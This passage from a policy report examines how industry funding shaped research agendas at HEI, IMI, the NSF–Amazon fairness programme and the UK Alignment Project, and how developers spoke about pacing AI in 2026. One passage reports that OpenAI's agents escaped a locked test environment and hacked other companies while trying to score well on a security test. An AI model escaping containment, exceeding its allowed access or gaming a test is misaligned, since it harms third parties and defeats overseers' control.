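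IMI did not publish its board minutes, and the NGOs relied partly on freedom of information requests for their report. An applicant in 2018 would have seen only the approved topics, and an audit of the proposals would not have shown that another topic had been refused.

In Corporate Europe Observatory's *New reports* (2020), the NGOs accused industry lobby groups of preventing meaningful investment in epidemic preparedness. The minutes support a narrower claim. A "regulatory topic" suggests work on how authorities assess products rather than a large vaccine programme, and the NGOs did not report why industry refused. IMI was also already funding ZAPI, a project on infections that pass from animals to people. Nobody can say whether the rejected topic would have produced a Covid-19 vaccine or treatment sooner.

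Neither EFPIA's statement nor the parts of IMI's reply reported by Fierce Biotech addressed the refusal. Its importance is still disputed, but the NGOs' account shows that industry could keep a subject out of a programme half funded by the public.

The Commission could evidently move IMI's agenda when the need was urgent and public. After the Ebola outbreak, IMI funded eight projects through a special call, and in March 2020 it opened a €45 million call on coronavirus treatments and tests, which led to eight more. Both calls used a single-stage procedure, which did not require a group of companies to commit before the call opened. The Commission had less success with a danger that had not yet arrived, and research on how to halt AI development would also address a danger of that kind.

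### Who could publish

IMI's partners also negotiated their own terms on data and publication. In 2013 the Mario Negri Institute, an Italian nonprofit, publicly withdrew over such terms from a project on antibiotic trials that received more than €100 million of EU money. By the institute's account, the drug company GSK had drafted an agreement of about 90 pages that would have required the institute to get permission to see data from its own trial and allowed GSK to block publication of the institute's analysis. The institute offered to wait two years before publishing, but GSK refused.

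When the institute asked for help, an official involved in IMI replied that it could not interfere in an agreement between partners. The institute had no such trouble in its other IMI projects, which did not involve clinical trials. But a university with fewer scruples or less money might have signed, so the episode still shows the danger of leaving publication rights to each contract. The Alignment Project did this when it told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the source of the money.

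### Fairness in AI, with Amazon

The closest precedent in AI is the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computer science, announced it in 2019. NSF and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The first call for proposals offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects.

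In that call, NSF (2019) barred Amazon from taking part in reviews, observing them or receiving information about individual proposals. Amazon would learn only totals, such as how many proposals arrived and how many received each rating. Once NSF had chosen the winners, it gave Amazon their names, institutions and budgets so that the company could pay its share. The Alignment Project has no equivalent rule and lets each funder score applications by its own criteria.

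NSF placed no such barrier around the subject of the call, which it issued jointly with Amazon. The stated goal was trustworthy systems that people would readily accept and companies would deploy, and the projects were expected to "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". Every team needed a lead researcher with computer science expertise, and every project had to show "computational innovation". Researchers who wanted to find out when an employer or a court should not use AI at all would have found it hard to meet those terms. But NSF also invited proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, and such a proof could embarrass a company that claimed to satisfy all of them.

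Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the programme in a May 2019 *Nature* column, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. He accepted that Amazon would not choose which projects received grants, but objected that NSF had given the company the legitimacy of NSF's review process and weakened public research as a counterweight to industry. He also thought Amazon kept contractual, technical and organisational means of promoting the projects that suited it.

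The terms partly support that last claim. Amazon paid through its own agreement with each team and could require reports, calls and visits. It could offer software and computing, and its researchers could advise the teams and take on their students as interns. One of the two yearly meetings for grant holders was in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. However, NSF limited nearly all of these powers. Teams did not have to accept Amazon's tools or advice, and advisers could not direct the research. Teams could not give Amazon confidential information, and they had to publish all their results promptly, delaying only to file patents.

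The remaining part of Benkler's objection mostly concerns scope and self-selection, since every applicant could see from the programme's title that Amazon was involved. AIwire (2019) reported that NSF's assurances had done little to satisfy sceptics, who feared that large technology companies were gaining too much influence over standards for fairness.

NSF defended the partnership in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, arguing that framing questions around real data and systems would let technology companies apply the results "rapidly and efficiently". This is a reasonable aim for a programme that wants to reduce discrimination in products people already use, but it also amounts to deliberately choosing research that companies can readily use, the equivalent of lab-compatible research in alignment.

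The awards covered topics beyond Amazon's products. In one round, NSF supported work on bias in hiring, medicine, education and criminal justice, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The 13 projects in the 2022 round covered topics including the theory of algorithms and the accessibility of speech recognition, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*. Amazon has an obvious interest in speech recognition because it sells voice assistants, but its interest in criminal justice is less obvious.

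These descriptions are not enough to show whether Amazon's involvement changed the mix. NSF has since closed the programme, so a researcher could compare its complete list of awards with fairness projects that NSF funded alone in the same years. Both groups would have the same funding agency and review standards, making this a closer comparison than any available for the Alignment Project. It still could not separate the effect of Amazon's money on the choice of topics from the effect of the call's wording.

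### The rules side by side

| Rule | Health Effects Institute | Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI2) | NSF and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of the money | Half of core funds | About half, mostly in kind | Up to half |
| Control of scope | Founders set the remit; sponsors can ask for studies | Companies drafted topics and could block others | Joint call by NSF and Amazon |
| Control of selection | Committee appointed without sponsors' approval | Independent experts, usually within topics that companies had agreed to support | NSF alone |
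| Publication rights | HEI publishes all results | Partners negotiated terms for each project | Prompt publication, with a delay for patents |
| Disclosure | Reviewers' commentary published with each study | Board minutes and project agreements kept private | Papers name both funders; published budgets leave out Amazon's part |

The entry on NSF's budgets comes from NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. The award list shows that Amazon contributed to a project but not how much.

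Industry's share was about half in all three programmes, so the share alone cannot explain why they worked so differently. Control over scope is a better candidate. IMI used independent experts to judge proposals, but critics and official evaluators still objected to how it chose topics. NSF excluded Amazon from selection completely, and the strongest remaining objection was to what the call invited. Rules on selection protect only the proposals that are submitted, so they cannot help topics that the call excludes.

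When a company commits its money may matter as much as any formal right it holds. Vehicle makers pay into HEI's core budget, and an HEI committee then decides how to spend it. IMI's companies usually decided topic by topic whether to take part, so they could shape the agenda by declining. A developer that pays into a general pool before officials write the call has less of this power, unless it expects to approve the call in return.

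For outcome bias, publication rights look more important. HEI had to publish the reanalysis whatever the result, so its sponsors could not block it, while GSK's proposed contract would have let the company decide whether to publish.

Three selected cases cannot prove any of this. They are well known partly because they were controversial, and less controversial programmes with the same rules may have turned out differently. The three also differ in many ways besides their rules. HEI's main public sponsor was a regulator, IMI explicitly aimed to strengthen European industry, and NSF's programme was less than a hundredth the size of IMI2. Any of these differences could explain what happened.

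A better test may come from IMI's successor, the Innovative Health Initiative, which began in 2021. According to the European Commission's evaluation, the new programme abolished the company-dominated topic groups, gave outsiders a firmly established way to suggest topics, and planned more calls that did not begin with a group of companies. Industry and other partners still have to cover at least 45 per cent of project costs. If neglected diseases now receive more attention, the change in who sets topics would be a plausible cause. But the programme also covers medical devices and digital health, and it began during a pandemic, so its topics would probably have shifted even under the old rules.

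## What critics, funders and developers say, and the rival explanations

Some alignment researchers have described how people in their field decide what to study, which published rules and lists of awards show little about. These researchers have first-hand knowledge, but many are also defending a career or promoting a different kind of research.

### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism is Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by late August. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped their companies build more capable AI, and that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

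Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. It began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more useful. Several of the researchers who developed it saw it as a step towards scalable oversight. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small RLHF model to those of GPT-3, an earlier model over 100 times larger that had no such training. Some OpenAI staff also justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, as alignment work, because they thought a model that looked things up would be more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT and some techniques from the RLHF work. ChatGPT's launch then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

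Others dispute how much RLHF mattered. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had simply learned from examples of good conversations. Ngo cites the raters' preferences as evidence against this, but the evidence is weak because GPT-3 had not learned from such examples either. The researcher Beth Barnes also thinks the raters' preferences probably exaggerate the benefit, since OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters.

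If Ngo is right, a public grant for lab-compatible research could speed up AI development as well as displace other topics. He expects work on scalable oversight, a major subject in AISI's agenda, to speed up development because a method for judging work that has no checkable answer would also supply training data for stronger models. But his historical account is about companies' own employees, and he offers no evidence that a developer's money changed a public programme. He is also not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

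The essay does suggest how developers' ideas could have reached AISI without any funding. Irving, who later ran the Alignment Project, proposed debate while he was at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind and pressed it to build large language models. Ngo quotes him as writing that safety research inside companies makes AI safer but also speeds up the field. Irving thought the arguments for such work were correct in many cases, but was uneasy about them. An agenda written under him would probably have included debate even if Anthropic had not contributed computing.

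Some people describe self-censorship. Ngo reread an old post about AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it, he thinks because he feared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that the company's publication review affected which projects people would take on. Anyone who expected a refusal would ask, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" But Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembered being relatively well insulated from commercial pressure. The last two accounts are about employees, but grant holders might also avoid projects if a funder could restrict their papers, which the Alignment Project's terms did not rule out.

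Researchers can also lose support without anyone refusing them a grant for political reasons. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, but published none of them and worked on theory instead. The member said the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money because "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". The group's funding has grown since the start of 2026. This is only one group's account, but it fits Holman and Bruner's model of selection by funding.

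Some people in the field argue more broadly on LessWrong that common views about how hard alignment is, and how well it is going, follow the developers' incentives, because the leading labs employ more than half of the field's talent. That figure is an insider's impression, and it weights people by ability, which nobody has measured.

Opinions differ in the way this argument predicts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Amodei "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a group outside the labs, thinks very low risk would take many years of slowdown. But people who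 already believe that alignment is manageable may also be more willing to join a developer. A survey could separate the two effects by asking the same researchers how difficult they think alignment is before they join a lab, a few years later and after they leave.

Developers might also influence researchers by setting research trends. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in one form of interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. This claim is now easier to test, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved their interpretability teams towards nearer-term work. If Hendrycks is right, independent funders' interpretability grants should soon shift the same way.

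### Replies in defence of lab-compatible work

In a reply to Ngo, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team conceded that many of his examples seemed right, but called it basically inevitable that progress in alignment helps companies sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, a method that stops a model from deceiving its users also makes the model a better product. The team leader argued that what mattered was therefore whether the work had done more harm than good, and that Ngo had not tried to measure the good.

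The team leader said AI could be worse. Current models could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly don't, and they often write out their reasoning in language that people can monitor. They are also of some use in tasks with no checkable answer, such as investigating another model's behaviour. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected but attributed most of it to luck. Neither could observe what would have happened without the research, and a public fund faces the same difficulty with its counterfactual portfolio.

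The same reply also supports the case for public money. The team leader said the team was publishing less than before, partly because some of its work reveals details of Anthropic's training methods or makes models more valuable. Publishing that work would mean arguing with colleagues who worry about competitors. A public fund that paid for similar research and required prompt publication would give outsiders results that a developer might keep to itself, even if every project were lab-compatible.

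An older dispute concerns jobs at AI companies. In early 2024, Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety research helps these companies turn AI into products and improves their reputation with recruits, politicians and customers. Ellen also complained that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, advertised jobs at these companies, including some unrelated to safety.

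A staff member who signed as Benjamin replied for 80,000 Hours. He said the organisation disagreed that such research was harmful overall, and thought a job at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". He pointed to a longer 80,000 Hours article giving its reasons. Ellen quoted that article's warning that people should take enormous care before joining an organisation "that might be a huge force for harm", and objected that readers could apply through the job board without seeing it. 80,000 Hours had removed one of the listings she complained about.

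Another participant offered a simpler defence, arguing that a lab would fill the job anyway, probably with someone less concerned about safety. This argument works better for an individual than for a public fund, because a fund adds little by paying for work that a developer would otherwise support.

### Other explanations for an agenda without pausing

None of this testimony shows that a developer kept research on pausing out of the Alignment Project. That research could be absent for at least four other reasons, and more than one may apply.

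**The British government wanted alignment research for its own reasons.** Transformer reported that, at the launch, the government said "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". Ministers who want businesses and public services to use AI have an obvious reason to pay for research that makes it trustworthy, and little reason to pay for research on stopping it. The White House had also called for funding of alignment research a week earlier. But developers may have helped to form ministers' views. If they did, the government's preference would be one of the ways they influenced the fund, and records of their meetings with ministers would be better evidence of that influence than the fund's own files.

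**Technical researchers may have proposed technical work because that is what they do.** A computer scientist with ten years in learning theory will probably propose a project on learning theory. The rejected applications would show how common this was, and a survey experiment could test whether the list of backers deterred anyone. Investigators would send researchers the same draft call, naming developers among the backers in a random half of the copies, and ask what they would propose. If 20 per cent would propose incompatible work when the call left out the developers and 10 per cent when it named them, about 200 answers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

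Researchers' interests also respond to demand. In 2024 Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described this as part of the reason language researchers took up a fashionable form of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." A shortage of proposals on pausing AI development could therefore partly result from what funders supported in earlier years.

**Pausing may be a matter for policy.** A commenter on Ngo's essay quoted another researcher's view that the bottleneck is "political will, not research". If so, an alignment fund would be right not to fund work on pausing. However, more than 1,200 AI company employees have since asked for new technical tools for slowing AI development, which suggests that some obstacles are technical. The policy explanation would be more convincing if the government paid for such research through another programme.

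**Philanthropists may share the developers' outlook or hold stakes in their companies.** Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, is the clearest case. His fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money. He was also an early investor in Anthropic and once sat in on its board meetings without a vote. His stake was likely to be worth billions of dollars when the company went public in November 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

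A pause would probably reduce the value of that stake, so Moskovitz has a financial reason to prefer other research. Yet he has publicly worried that Anthropic and AI are advancing too quickly for society to control, and says he invested to promote safety. Coefficient Giving has also funded work that was awkward for a developer. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of another company's systems by OpenAI's AI agents. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so an equally awkward investigation of Anthropic would be a better test of independence.

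This explanation applies more to the whole field than to the Alignment Project, which does not list Coefficient Giving among its backers. Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in roughly two years from January 2024, so its preferences affect what researchers are used to proposing. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the figure.

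Developers' own wealth may soon matter more. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. A fund could then depend on a developer's value even if it named no developer among its backers. If groups that recommend binding limits on AI grew more slowly than other safety groups as this money arrived, that would be an early warning of bias.

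| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The government's own aims | Drafts that left out pausing before any company saw them | A draft that included pausing until a backer commented |
| Researchers' habits | Few proposals on pausing, whoever the backers are | More such proposals when the call names no developer |
| Pausing belongs to policy | Public money for pausing research in another programme | No public programme that accepts it |
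| Philanthropists' outlook | The same gaps among donors with and without stakes | Much more pausing research from donors who work closely with the labs |
| Philanthropists' stakes | More pausing research from donors without stakes | No difference between the two groups of donors |

The government's own aims are the explanation that best fits the existing evidence, because the publicly funded British programmes described earlier also left out pausing AI development. The evidence cannot show whether researchers' habits played a part, because AISI has not published the proposals it rejected.

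### What developers said in 2026

Critics who allege bias assume that developers do not want research on slowing or limiting AI. That was reasonable when AISI wrote its agenda in 2025, but the developers' public positions have since changed.

Anthropic moved first, warning on 4 June 2026 that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. It said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). This wording was more cautious than the call for a global pause that some news outlets reported.

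In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score well on a security test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

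A week after the disclosure, employees of several developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

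*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

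The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

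Critics thought this was far too little. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagined six more generations of Anthropic's models once AI begins to improve itself. Waits of 14 days per generation would add up to 84 days, and waits of 90 days to about a year and a half. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

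Later on the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented the limits as a way to keep people in charge, but also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in those safeguards grew and as people became more capable.

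These statements may be sincere and still serve the companies. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). If the companies help to write those rules, the rules will probably be ones they find acceptable.

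### Whether capability limits are still incompatible

A binding capability limit is still incompatible by definition, since it caps a developer's models. But the assumption that developers would therefore oppose research on it is now weaker.

A developer that refuses to slow down alone may still be willing to slow down with its rivals. It might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but fear slowing down while the others do not. A reliable way to check on rivals would remove much of that fear, so research on verification could appeal to a developer even though the same method would let governments check on the developer too.

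The details of a restriction matter more than the word "limit":

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days | Lawmakers |
| OpenAI's limits | Stay below an agreed level until safeguards are ready | Developers, by agreement |
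| Lifland's pause | Stop research and development during negotiations | Governments |

Research for OpenAI's proposal would include measuring how far a model outperforms people. A company could use these measurements to manage its own releases without accepting any outside limit. Research for Lifland's proposal would include ways to detect secret development during a halt. If a future public fund supported many projects of the first kind and none of the second, it would be funding work on capability limits but could still be biased towards the developers' preferences. An auditor would need to record how long each proposed restriction lasts and who controls it.

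Academic work on pacing can also be hard to classify. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan of Texas A&M University models a developer that gives 50 per cent of its computing to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. A regulator wants more for safety, which has to come from one of the other two uses. In the main scenario, progress depends on computing as follows:

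pace of progress = research productivity of the current model × √(research share × total computing)

Cutting the research share from 50 to 40 per cent would therefore slow progress by about 11 per cent, while taking the computing from customers instead would not slow it. Customers would lose some service now, but they would not wait longer for better models or for the computing that becomes available when development ends.

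Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing depends on how much computing customers would receive after that point. In the main scenario, customers should give it up if their later share would exceed 63.5 per cent, and capability research should if the share would be lower. Taking computing from customers could suit a developer, while taking it from capability research could slow the developer down, so the project belongs in the undecided class. Gan notes that one developer's accounts for 2026 attribute at least 73 per cent of its computing spending to uses other than serving paying customers, which in the model favours taking the computing from capability research.

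Gan's model also limits the delay to any stage of progress to 12 months, so it can compare ways of slowing down but cannot assess an open-ended pause. Amodei's proposals helped prompt the paper, so a developer's public statements can influence what academics study even when the developer pays them nothing.

There is no clear public example of a developer paying outside researchers to study how to verify or enforce a pause or a capability limit. The nearest case is the developers' AI Safety Fund, which pays for tests of dangerous capabilities.

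A shortage of money cannot explain the gap. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, more than 25 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026, for the pledge). In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, individual employees asked the US government to support the new tools, so the letter did not commit any company to paying for them.

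The Alignment Project cannot show whether the developers' new positions would affect a public agenda, because AISI announced its only awards four months before Anthropic's first statement.
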